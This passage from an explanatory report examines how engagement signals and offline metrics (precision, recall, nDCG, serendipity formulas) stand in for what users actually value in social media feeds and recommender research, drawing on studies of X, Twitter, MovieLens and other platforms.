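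Publishing code also doesn't show that the company runs it. In July 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the company's entire code base after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would find differences between the published code and the running system, but it would not establish whether likes, replies and copied links are good evidence of what users value.

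### Estimating value with an anchor

Someone has to choose the weights in formulas like Facebook's and X's, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the choice is right. In their Twitter study, Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to estimate the weights from data instead. They wanted to find *P*(*V* = 1 | behaviors), the probability that the user values an item given everything the user did with it. The hidden variable *V* is 1 if the user values the item and 0 otherwise.

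Since no log records *V*, the researchers needed an anchor, which is one behavior whose relation to value they could assume. They chose pressing the "See less often" button and set *P*(*V* = 1 | button pressed) to 0.

Suppose 1,000 users click on a notification and 35 then press the button. If users never press it for a notification they value, none of those 35 valued the notification. If 10% of the users who didn't value it press the button, there must be 350 such users. The other 650 valued it, so there is a 65% chance that a user who clicks values the notification. This is the same correction as for a click metric, with the button as the imperfect test.

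The 10% is hard to estimate because the log doesn't record which users pressed nothing but also didn't value the notification. To estimate the equivalent quantities, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that its algorithm selected, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. They describe this step as a heuristic that gives a rough estimate. It can go wrong if, for instance, Twitter trained the algorithm to attract clicks, because the selected notifications would then get more clicks for reasons other than value.

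The method also requires a diagram of which behaviors depend on which others, and the results were sensitive to it. The researchers fitted three versions to three days of notification data, starting from a 50% chance that a user valued a given notification. The simplest version assumed that all behaviors were independent once value was known, and most of the probabilities it produced were negative, which is impossible. A second version put the probability of value after a click at 0.316, which would make clicking a sign that the user did not value the notification. The researchers traced this result to a link missing from the diagram, since people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". With the link added, the probability rose to 0.652 for a click, 0.772 for watching a video and 0.932 for a reply.

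These figures look sensible, but that is weak evidence that the final version measures value, because the researchers had rejected earlier versions partly for producing results that didn't look sensible. They recommended checking the estimates against user surveys, but had not yet done so. They also warned against using the "favorite" button, Twitter's name for a like, as an anchor, because people sometimes press it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

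Anger is a problem for this method too. Someone who replies angrily to a tweet may never press "See less often", and the model will then tend to count the reply as a sign of value. The estimate of 0.932 for replies could therefore be too high, particularly outside the notifications on which the researchers tested it.

### Engagement compared with what users say

A more direct test is to ask people about the posts in their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, while hiding the page from the user. The researchers mixed these in random order with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about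 every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Because both sets came from the same user at the same time, differences in whom people follow can't explain these results by themselves. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Labels from the language model GPT-4 produced broadly similar results to the users' own judgments.

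The answers about preference were less one-sided. Pandey and Milli write in a summary of the study that users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones overall, but not its political tweets. Engagement was therefore a somewhat useful proxy for what people wanted to see, but it failed for political content, which was the most likely to start an argument. Facebook's data scientists had also identified politics and news as the area where MSI did harm.

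The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten of the twenty tweets that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but it may also have reinforced the opinions users already held. In this exploratory part of the study, the researchers could only rearrange tweets they had already collected. Nobody used the third feed over days or weeks, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have been more satisfied with it or kept returning to it. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one.

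*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments that reordered users' own X feeds by the values they chose as important. Users then saw the reordered feed beside the engagement-based one without being told which was which. They could tell the two apart, though less easily when they had combined several values in complicated ways. This shows that ranking by engagement had not already produced the same feed, but not that users preferred the reordered one.

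In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from each user's "Following" feed, which comes from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm compiles. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values.

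Posts from followed accounts matched users' stated values fairly well, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify did not, and the overall correlation was negative. The researchers traced this to replies. Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from the far more common likes. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers, in their own account republished by Stuff, make the more limited claim that people engage with plenty of posts they agree with, but that their replies tend to go to posts they disagree with.

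The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers' evidence suggests that Democrats object more strongly to the posts they reply to, but Ziv Epstein, the lead author, told 404 Media that there might also be more right-wing content on X (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The study was observational, so the researchers did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies. A clash of values is also an imperfect sign of an unwanted post. Someone who cares about tolerance may want to read opposing views, and Epstein thought that many people do. This may be one reason the result looks worse for X than the earlier survey, in which people judged each tweet individually and slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

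X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed the explanation. Bier wrote that reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led to more of the same content. According to Bier, X gave the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" in July 2026, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code that X published in August contains a similar change, but for original posts by the user's mutual followers, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, so the new weight of 20 is four times the old one rather than 15 times. Bier also didn't say in the statement how X defined or counted ragebait.

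## Relevance measured by clicks and ratings in recommender research

X's engineers can change a weight and watch how millions of people respond, but most academic researchers who design recommender systems have no users of their own. They instead test a new system on a log of what people did on an existing platform, which is called offline evaluation. Online tests show recommendations to real users, usually comparing two systems on randomly chosen groups (an A/B test), while user studies ask recruited participants for their opinions. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of one branch of the field, found that 88% of studies used offline evaluation, 8% ran user studies and a single paper ran an online test. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls offline evaluation the dominant approach in recommender research generally.

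A typical test starts with a log such as MovieLens-32M, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 200,000 people. The researcher hides part of the log, often the most recent ratings, and trains the recommender on the rest. The recommender then ranks films for each user, and the researcher counts how many of that user's hidden films appear near the top.

Relevance here means whether an item suits the user. The formulas refer to "relevant" items, but the code counts items that the user had already clicked, bought or rated but that were hidden from the recommender. Researchers also use these items as the relevance component of more complex scores, such as serendipity.

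### Precision, recall and nDCG

Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021) give the standard formulas in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*. For one user, let *rel* be the set of relevant items and *rec*ₖ the first *k* items the system recommends. A hit is an item in both sets.

Precision@*k* = |*rel* ∩ *rec*ₖ| / *k*

Recall@*k* = |*rel* ∩ *rec*ₖ| / |*rel*|

Precision is the share of recommendations that are hits, and recall is the share of relevant items that the system found. Neither depends on the order of the list. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives more credit to hits near the top:

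DCG@*k* = sum of 1 / log₂(*j* + 1) over the positions *j* of all hits

nDCG@*k* = DCG@*k* / (the highest DCG@*k* that any list could reach)

A hit in first place earns 1, and hits in the next four places earn 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39.

Suppose a user has four hidden films and the system recommends five, with hits in first and fourth place. Precision is 2/5, or 0.4, and recall is 2/4, or 0.5. DCG is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would start with all four hidden films and have a DCG of 2.56, so nDCG is 1.43/2.56, or 0.56. If the hits were in fourth and fifth place instead, precision and recall would stay the same but nDCG would fall to 0.32. Researchers usually average these scores over all users.

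The other three films on the list count as failures, whether the user disliked the look of them or never came across them. A system that recommends an excellent film the user has never heard of therefore scores worse than one that recommends a film the user went on to watch without its help.

### Clicks as exposure times relevance

Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2020) model this problem in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. In their model, a user clicks on an item if two things are true: the user was exposed to it, and it is relevant to the user. With *Y*, *O* and *R* equal to 1 for a click, exposure and relevance, and 0 otherwise,

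*Y* = *O* × *R*, and *P*(*Y* = 1) = *θγ*,

where *θ* is the probability of exposure and *γ* the probability of relevance. The log contains only *Y*.

Compare a heavily promoted song with an obscure one:

| | Promoted song | Obscure song |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exposure, *θ* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of relevance, *γ* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a click, *θγ* | 24% | 18% |

The obscure song is three times as likely to be relevant, but the promoted one gets more clicks. A test that counts clicks as relevance therefore rewards a system for recommending the promoted song.

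If the exposure probability is known, we can correct for it by dividing each click by that probability. The expected value of *Y*/*θ* is *θγ*/*θ*, which is *γ*. Among 1,000 users, the promoted song gets about 240 clicks and the obscure song gets about 180. Dividing these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 300 and 900, the correct numbers of users for whom each song is relevant. Saito and colleagues apply the same weights when they train a recommender. A click on the obscure song then counts as five positive examples and minus four negative ones, which is strange for any single click but correct on average.

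This is a special case of the correction for an imperfect yes-or-no test. Users click relevant items at the rate *t* = *θ* and irrelevant items at the rate *f* = 0, so (reading − *f*)/(*t* − *f*) becomes reading/*θ*. Setting *f* to zero is a strong assumption, because it means that users never click an irrelevant item, even one with a tempting thumbnail. The model also assumes that everyone who sees a relevant item clicks on it, and that exposure and relevance both have probabilities above zero and are independent for a given user and item. Independence could fail when someone searches for a song they want to hear, because the song's relevance then causes the exposure.

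Even when all the assumptions hold, the corrected numbers can be noisy. The variance of *Y*/*θ* for one user and item is

*θγ*/*θ*² − *γ*² = *γ*(1/*θ* − *γ*).

The variance of the corrected clicks is 0.285 for the promoted song and 3.69 for the obscure one. Asking users directly whether the obscure song was relevant would give a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Estimating its relevance equally precisely from corrected clicks therefore takes 41 times as many users.

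Saito and colleagues reduce the variance by clipping, which replaces any exposure probability below a chosen minimum with that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the variance for the obscure song falls from 3.69 to 0.59, but its estimated relevance falls from 0.9 to 0.18/0.5, or 0.36. Clipping brings back part of the bias that the correction was supposed to remove. In their experiments, Saito and colleagues used much lower minimums, between 0.01 and 0.1.

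A harder problem is that the log doesn't record exposure. In their test on real data, Saito and colleagues estimated it as the square root of the ratio of an item's clicks to those of the most popular item. But popularity depends on relevance as well as exposure. If the promoted song is the most popular, its estimated exposure is 1, and the obscure song's is √(180/240), or 0.87. The corrected figures are then 0.24 and 0.21, so the promoted song still leads. Dividing by the square root of popularity can narrow the gap between two songs' overall click rates but never reverse their order. The correction can still change which recommender wins a test, because it gives more credit for finding rarely clicked items.

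The researchers tested the method on ratings from a Yahoo music service. For the test data, users rated randomly selected songs, so promotion could not affect which songs they rated. Training with the correction improved DCG for the top five songs by 20.4% over an earlier method that also modeled exposure. But for rare songs, the earlier method was better at choosing the single top recommendation, possibly because the exposure estimates were rough.

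### Clicks and satisfaction

Researchers and companies rely on behavior largely because direct answers are scarce. The short-video company Kuaishou asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers respond less than 2% of the time. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

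Viewers who answered that they were satisfied were more active than usual on that video, and dissatisfied viewers were less active. But the question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so Kuaishou never asks people who click and leave at once, whose clicks are probably the most misleading. Li and colleagues trained the recommender on the answers as well as on behavior. In a week-long A/B test on two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%. Improving satisfaction therefore didn't require reducing watch time, at least over one week.

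*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) makes a case for preferring clicks to ratings. Users of Asta, a tool that finds and summarizes research papers, gave a thumbs up or down to less than 2% of its reports, but clicked on links in at least 15% of its paper-search reports. Those who clicked were also more likely to return than those who gave a thumbs up. But returning is also a behavior, so it is only indirect evidence of satisfaction. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (Beel, 2015) compares clicks with ratings more directly. In the research-paper recommender it studied, click-through rate, the share of recommendations that users clicked, had a correlation of 0.78 with users' ratings.

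A click-through rate can also rise without many more clicks. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a field study of a news site, personalization raised the rate partly because each user saw 11.7% fewer recommendations. With the same number of clicks, that drop would raise the rate by 13%. Users may have seen fewer recommendations because they found something to read sooner, which would be a good sign, or because they were losing interest in the page.

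### Offline scores and live results

Offline tests suffer from missing exposure as well as the problems with clicks. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They trained 97 configurations of standard recommenders on MovieLens ratings and ranked them twice, once using ordinary offline tests and once using the judgments of 51 MovieLens users, who had said how much they wanted to watch each film in a pool of recommendations.

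The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When the task was to fill the top ten with films that users were very interested in, the best offline design reached only 0.29, which means the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of recommenders, compared with 50% for guessing. For the top 100, the best design reached 0.43, or about 72% of pairs. The recommender that did best by users' own judgments came 40th in the offline ranking that agreed best with those judgments.

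The researchers repeated the comparison with KuaiRec, a dataset from Kuaishou that includes nearly complete viewing records for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. Every offline design correlated negatively with the reference ranking, between −0.17 and −0.59, so the ordinary test tended to favor the worse recommenders. The reference ranking was based on how much of each video people watched, so this result concerns missing data, not satisfaction. The researchers note that the data lacked a usable time order and that some recommenders had to treat viewing time as a rating, either of which could explain part of the reversal.

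Offline scores predicted live results better at the German online retailer OTTO. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) tested five settings of one recommender on five random groups of customers, with about 26.5 million impressions in total. A 1% increase in recall for the top 20 products predicted a 0.9% increase in click-through rate. It also predicted a 0.2% decrease in the share of clicks that led to an order, although total sales still rose. Recall was therefore useful to OTTO, but the test was favorable because the five settings belonged to the same model and the offline score used hidden clicks to predict live clicks.

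Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) found a much weaker relationship between offline metrics and live clicks in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*. They ran five models on each of five commercial services. The model with the highest ordinary recall also had the highest live click-through rate 12.86% of the time, less than the 20% expected from picking at random. When they used only earlier behavior to predict later behavior and gave less credit for popular items, this rose to 34.29%. The percentages match 9 and 24 correct picks out of 70, from 14 list lengths on each service. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because picks on the same service are not independent and the researchers chose the popularity penalty that worked best on these five services.

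A company that records how likely its system was to show each item doesn't have to guess exposure. It can reweight its log to estimate how another algorithm would have performed. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) compared this method with A/B testing in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. In 10,000 simulated trials with two fairly similar algorithms, plain A/B averages picked the worse algorithm 27.49% of the time and the reweighted log only 9.05%. This is surprising, because the log's estimate for the new algorithm was less precise. But the log used the same data for both algorithms, so an unusual sample tended to push both estimates in the same direction. For two estimates *A* and *B*,

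Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the last term reduces the error in the difference. In an A/B test with separate groups of users, that term is zero.

Reweighting works badly when the log has little data on the items that a new algorithm would show. Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*. An advertising system shows one ad 99% of the time and spreads 10,000 other impressions over a million alternatives. Each alternative has an expected 0.01 impressions, so a single click on one gives it an estimated click rate of 1/0.01, or 10,000%. Even when its estimate is accurate, reweighting doesn't correct problems with the outcome being estimated, such as a mismatch between clicks and relevance.

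### Different formulas under the same name

Even researchers who accept hidden items as relevant may calculate metrics from them differently. Tamm and colleagues gave ten software libraries the same recommendations and the same hidden MovieLens ratings. All ten returned 0.058 for precision and 0.096 for recall in the top 20, but their results differed on every other metric in the comparison.

Some of their variants are easy to apply to the earlier example, which has four hidden films and hits in first and fourth place on a list of five. Average precision normally adds the precision at the position of each hit, here 1/1 + 2/4 = 1.5, and divides the sum by the number of relevant items.

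| What the library computed | Five-film example | Tamm and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate: whether there was any hit | 1 | 0.475 |
| Hit rate: the number of hits | 2 | 1.15 |
| Average precision, divided by the number of relevant items | 0.375 | 0.032 |
| Average precision, divided by the length of the list | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| Average precision, using every position and not just the hits | 0.55 | 0.073 |
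| nDCG | 0.56 | 0.093 |
| "nDCG" without the final division | 1.43 | 0.463 |

Some of these differences are legitimate choices and others are bugs. The library Elliot averaged precision over every position, although its documentation described the usual version, which averages precision only at the positions of hits. In NeuRec, a mistaken running total in the divisor reduced average precision to 0.003. The library that counted hits accompanied a paper that described hit rate as whether the list contained the hidden item. For details, that paper cited another, which gave the formula for recall.

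Tamm and colleagues' explanation of one difference seems incomplete. They attribute an nDCG of 0.08 in one library to its use of natural logarithms instead of base 2. But nDCG is DCG divided by the highest possible DCG, and changing the base multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Something else in the code must have contributed.

Calculating a metric differently can change which system scores highest. Mean reciprocal rank is normally 1 divided by the position of the first hit, averaged over users, but the library DaisyRec added up the reciprocals of the positions of all hits. A list whose only hit is in first place scores 1 under both definitions. A list with hits in second, third and fourth place scores 0.5 under the usual definition but 1.08 under DaisyRec's, which puts it ahead of the first list.

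Readers often can't find out which version of a metric a paper used. Tamm and colleagues examined 15 papers that introduced recommender models. Five defined their metrics in full, and three cited a source that did. The other seven, or 47%, gave only a partial description or cited a source without the formulas. One paper used a different formula for recall, which all ten libraries had computed the same way, so precision was the only metric that everyone understood the same way. The sample was small, but it included well-known models that later researchers use for comparison. Programs that score language models' output differ in similar ways.

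### Ratings, missing predictions and candidates

An exact formula can still leave researchers to choose what counts as relevant. Bellogín and Said (2021) discuss several such choices in *Improving Accountability in Recommender Systems Research Through Reproducibility*. With ratings, researchers usually set a threshold, such as four stars out of five. Suppose the user in the example gave the four hidden films 5, 4, 3 and 2 stars, and the system found only the films rated 4 and 2. If every rated film counts as relevant, precision is 0.4. If only films with at least four stars count, it is 0.2, because the two-star film, which the user disliked, no longer counts. A fixed threshold treats a strict user who rarely gives four stars as someone who likes almost nothing, so some researchers set a separate threshold for each user.

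Software libraries also differ in how they use ratings to compute nDCG. Some ignore the size of the rating, while RankSys raises 2 to the power of the rating, which is reasonable for ratings up to five stars. But when Bellogín and Said ran RankSys on music data that recorded how often people had listened to each item, the calculation involved numbers as large as 2 to the power of 99,865 and returned no valid score.

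Another choice arises when a system can't predict a rating for some items. Bellogín and Said give an example in which a user's actual ratings are 5, 3, 1 and 3. One system predicts 4, 2, 1 and 2. Another predicts 4 for the first item and 1 for the third, but nothing for the other two. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, depends on what the code does with the gaps:

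| Treatment of missing predictions | Complete system | System with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Count them as 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Count them as 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better, so the system with gaps wins under two of the three rules. Skipping the gaps rewards a system for avoiding difficult predictions. Bellogín and Said recommend always reporting coverage alongside accuracy. Coverage includes the share of users and items for which a system can make recommendations.

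Bellogín and Said found the largest differences when they compared whole evaluation programs. For the same type of model on the same MovieLens data, the LensKit library computed an nDCG of 0.954 and RankSys computed 0.100. They then evaluated both libraries' recommendations with a single program, so that they could control which items each system ranked. On a set of Yelp reviews, when the systems ranked only the items that each user had rated in the hidden data, LensKit's model had a slightly higher nDCG, 0.896 to 0.882. When the systems ranked all the items that the user had not already rated, RankSys's model scored higher, 0.029 to 0.000. Ranking all these items is much harder, but it is closer to what a recommender has to do for real users, since nobody knows in advance which items they will rate.

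## Serendipity scores in recommender research

Serendipity scores require several difficult judgments about each item, whereas precision and nDCG require only one, which is whether the item suits the user. In recommender research, serendipity roughly means a pleasant surprise, and researchers took an interest in it because a system that only matches past tastes keeps recommending more of the same. *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (de Lima and Peres, 2018) quotes the usual definition, from Herlocker and colleagues, that a recommendation is serendipitous if it leads the user to "a surprisingly interesting item" they might never have found alone.

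By this definition the item has to interest the user, surprise them, and be something they would probably have missed. Researchers usually call these components relevance (or usefulness), unexpectedness and novelty. Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback* and found several meanings for novelty and unexpectedness. A novel film can be one that the user has never heard of, has heard of but not seen, or has seen and forgotten. An unexpected film can be one that the user didn't expect to like, didn't expect the system to recommend, wouldn't have found alone, or came across while looking for something else. It can also be one that differs from what the user normally watches. A log of ratings records none of this, so every formula that runs on a log needs proxies.

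### Formulas and their proxies

Several formulas measure surprise by comparison with a deliberately simple recommender, such as a list of the most popular items, and treat anything it would also recommend as obvious. De Lima and Peres trace this idea to Murakami and colleagues (2007), whose formula takes the amount by which the tested system's predicted score for an item exceeds the simple recommender's, and multiplies it by the item's similarity to things the user rated highly. Ge and colleagues (2010) instead remove the simple recommender's items from the tested system's list and average the usefulness of the remaining items.

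Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin (2011) use a larger set of expected items. It contains the simple program's list, everything the user has already rated, and anything sufficiently similar to those items. If *L* is the list of recommendations, *E* the set of expected items and *U* the set of useful ones, serendipity is the share of recommendations that are useful and not expected:

serendipity = |(*L* \ *E*) ∩ *U*| / |*L*|

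The formula leaves researchers to decide what belongs in *E* and *U*. *Latent Unexpected Recommendations* (2020) reports a share of this kind, usually with a linear regression as the simple program, and counts an item as useful if its utility is above average. Zheng and colleagues counted an item as unexpected if it was in neither the 50 most popular nor the 50 most highly rated. In *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues object that such a rule applies the same threshold to everyone. It would treat a film critic and an occasional viewer as having the same expectations.

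Another group of formulas measures surprise as an item's distance from the items a user already knows. Zhang and colleagues average the item's similarity to all of them, while Kaminskas and Bridge use its distance from the closest one. Suppose a user has watched nine westerns and one horror film, and the system recommends a second horror film. Its distance is 0.9 from each western and 0.1 from the first horror film. The recommendation looks surprising by average distance (0.82) but obvious by minimum distance (0.1).

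Distance formulas are also easy to get backwards. Zhang and colleagues call their average similarity "unserendipity", because a lower value means more surprise. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) attributes a very similar formula to earlier work but labels it "unexpectedness". As printed, this formula gives the highest unexpectedness scores to the items most like a user's past ones. It also sums the similarities without dividing by the number of past items, so users with long histories tend to get higher scores. The formula alone doesn't show whether anyone's code has the same faults.

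Researchers also combine the components in different ways. SNPR, a system that recommends places to visit, adds them, giving relevance a weight of 70%, according to Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025) in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*. A place with a relevance of 1 and an unexpectedness of 0 scores 0.70. A place with 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.66 (0.42 + 0.24), so the completely predictable place scores higher. Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, criticize sums because a high value on one component can hide a low value on another. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) multiplies the user's actual rating by an estimate of surprise. If we multiply the components in the example, the predictable place scores 0 and the other 0.48.

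### Ten films under two formulas

Suppose a system recommends ten films to a user who later watches and rates all of them:

| Film | User's rating | Popularity rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 stars | 3 |
| B | 4 stars | 6 |
| C | 5 stars | 8 |
| D | 4 stars | 22 |
| E | 4 stars | 35 |
| F | 3 stars | 41 |
| G | 5 stars | 140 |
| H | 3 stars | 210 |
| I | 4 stars | 320 |
| J | 2 stars | 480 |

Suppose the simple program recommends the most popular films, and a film is useful if its rating reaches a threshold. Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin's formula divides the number of useful, unexpected films by ten. Ge and colleagues' formula divides the same number by the number of unexpected films. If the simple program recommends the ten most popular films and the threshold is four stars, seven recommendations (D to J) are unexpected and four of those are useful, so the scores are 4/10 and 4/7 respectively.

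| Stars needed | Share of all ten, top-10 baseline | Share of unexpected films, top-10 baseline | Share of all ten, top-50 baseline | Share of unexpected films, top-50 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 86% | 30% | 75% |
| 4 | 40% | 57% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 14% | 10% | 25% |

The same list for the same user scores from 10% to 86%, and a paper could report any of these numbers as serendipity. The same choice can also affect the formulas differently. If only five-star films count as useful, expanding the baseline from the top 10 to the top 50 films leaves the first formula at 10% but raises the second from 14% to 25%, because the larger baseline removes three films that were not useful. A system that recommended nine hits and one obscure film the user loved would score 10% on the first formula and 100% on the second.

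The rest of Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin's expected set also affects the score. If film I is a sequel to something the user has rated, it is probably similar enough to count as expected. With the top-50 baseline and a four-star threshold, counting this one film as expected cuts the score from 20% to 10%.

The example assumes that the user rated every film, but in an offline test unrated films count as failures. Users are least likely to have come across and rated films outside the popularity list, so missing data affects serendipity scores more than it affects ordinary precision. If this user had rated only films A, B and C, every score in the table would be zero.

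### The MovieLens survey

Kotkov and colleagues surveyed users of the film site MovieLens in April 2017 to find out which films users would call novel and unexpected. They emailed 2,305 people who had recently given at least five films 3.5 stars or more. They asked each person about the five least popular of these films, because the person was more likely to have discovered them through MovieLens than through friends or television. After removing films that users said they hadn't watched, the researchers had 2,146 sets of answers from 475 people, each about one film.

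Users said how much they agreed with eight statements about each film. Two concerned novelty: that they first heard of the film from MovieLens, and that MovieLens influenced their decision to watch it. Four concerned unexpectedness: whether they had expected to enjoy the film, whether they would normally have discovered it on their own, whether it differed from what they usually watched, and whether the recommendation surprised them. Pairing each novelty statement with each unexpectedness statement gave eight definitions of serendipity. The remaining two statements asked whether users were glad they had watched the film and whether it had broadened their preferences. For relevance, also a component of serendipity, the researchers used a rating of at least 3.5 stars as a proxy.

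Most of the eight kinds of serendipity were associated with broader preferences, as was each version of novelty and unexpectedness on its own. But one version of unexpectedness was also associated with lower satisfaction. This was apparently the version in which users had not expected to enjoy the film, since a labeling rule that later researchers took from the survey omits it. Two formulas can therefore both be described as measuring unexpectedness even though one rewards films that users like less.

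Serendipity was also rare among the films that users rated on MovieLens, at most 8.5% of which were serendipitous by any of the eight definitions. Among recommendations that users received and followed, the figure was up to 69%. Both are upper limits, because the researchers deliberately picked less popular films. The definitions partly explain the gap, since a film qualifies only if MovieLens introduced the user to it or influenced the decision to watch it, and a recommendation that the user followed has usually done so.

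The researchers published the answers as the Serendipity-2018 dataset. According to its documentation by GroupLens (2018), the research group that runs MovieLens, the dataset contains 2,150 answers from 481 users about 1,678 films, along with almost 10 million ordinary ratings. It differs slightly from the data in the paper because a few people replied late or changed their answers.

Later researchers have computed "serendipity" from these answers in at least three ways. Tokutake and Okamoto (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?*, counted an answer as serendipitous if the respondent agreed with at least one novelty statement and at least one of three unexpectedness statements, and 277 of the 2,150 answers (13%) qualified. Tokutake and colleagues averaged the responses to six statements and rounded the result, which put 221 answers (10%) above the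 midpoint. Kang and colleagues averaged the responses to three statements about unexpectedness and left out novelty.

These rules can give different results for the same answers. Suppose a user strongly agrees that MovieLens introduced the film and that it was different from the usual, is neutral on whether they expected to enjoy it, and strongly disagrees with the other three statements. The 2024 rule counts the film as serendipitous, but the average of the six answers is (5 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6, or 2.7, which rounds to neutral. Asking people directly is better than guessing from a log, but the result still depends on how their answers are converted into a score.

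### How users describe serendipity

Kotkov and colleagues took their definitions from earlier research and asked users to apply them. Binst and colleagues instead interviewed 17 people in Belgium between July and December 2024 about discoveries they had made on services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix, and built a definition from the answers. They concluded that a serendipitous encounter is unintentional and has to feel fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. Each of these three qualities can come about in several ways. For example, content can be refreshing because it is new to the user, differs from their normal choices, or revives an old interest.

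Some of the interviewees' best discoveries would score low under the standard formulas. One man found a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify's song radio, and he and his friends now go to a festival in The Hague every year. The music suited his existing taste, so a formula based on distance from past items would give it a low score. Another rediscovered Taylor Swift through a TikTok trend, then collected her records and traveled to a concert. Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin's expected set would rule out her songs if he had rated them years before. A distance formula would give a higher score to the moccasins one man bought, which he would never normally have considered.

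The researchers think this explains an old contradiction, in which a serendipitous item has to be close to the user's profile to be relevant but far from it to be unexpected. They believe earlier researchers had combined two different experiences, one that deepens a taste and one that broadens it. The sample was small and entirely Belgian, and the interviewers assumed from the start that serendipity had to be unintentional.

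*The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, October 2026) presented a questionnaire based on the interviews and dropped the assumption that an encounter had to be unintentional. People who open an app designed for discovering music are looking for something new, so the old rule made it hard to count anything they found there as serendipitous. The paper states the change openly and explains it, but a study using the 2025 definition may count fewer cases than one using the 2026 version.

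Binst and Smets developed the questionnaire because researchers who did survey users often measured something else. Many used ResQue, a general questionnaire about recommender systems that has no question on serendipity. Its developers suggested using its novelty questions instead, because the distinction between the two words would confuse people. In an earlier experiment that Kotkov and colleagues describe, researchers did ask users directly whether recommendations were serendipitous. They found no significant differences between systems and blamed the complexity of the word. But the novelty questions can't distinguish a welcome discovery from an unfamiliar item the user doesn't care about.

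Binst and Smets looked for wording that people understood by watching 27 people use a familiar platform and then asking them to think aloud as they answered the questionnaire. Even "novel" confused some respondents, so the final version asks whether they encountered something they "did not know about yet". Each condition's score is its highest answer, and every condition in the chosen kind of serendipity must reach at least "somewhat agree", so a high score for novelty can't make up for a lack of interest. The interviews are good evidence that people understand the questions, but Binst and Smets haven't yet used the answers to test any formula.

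### Scores compared with users' answers

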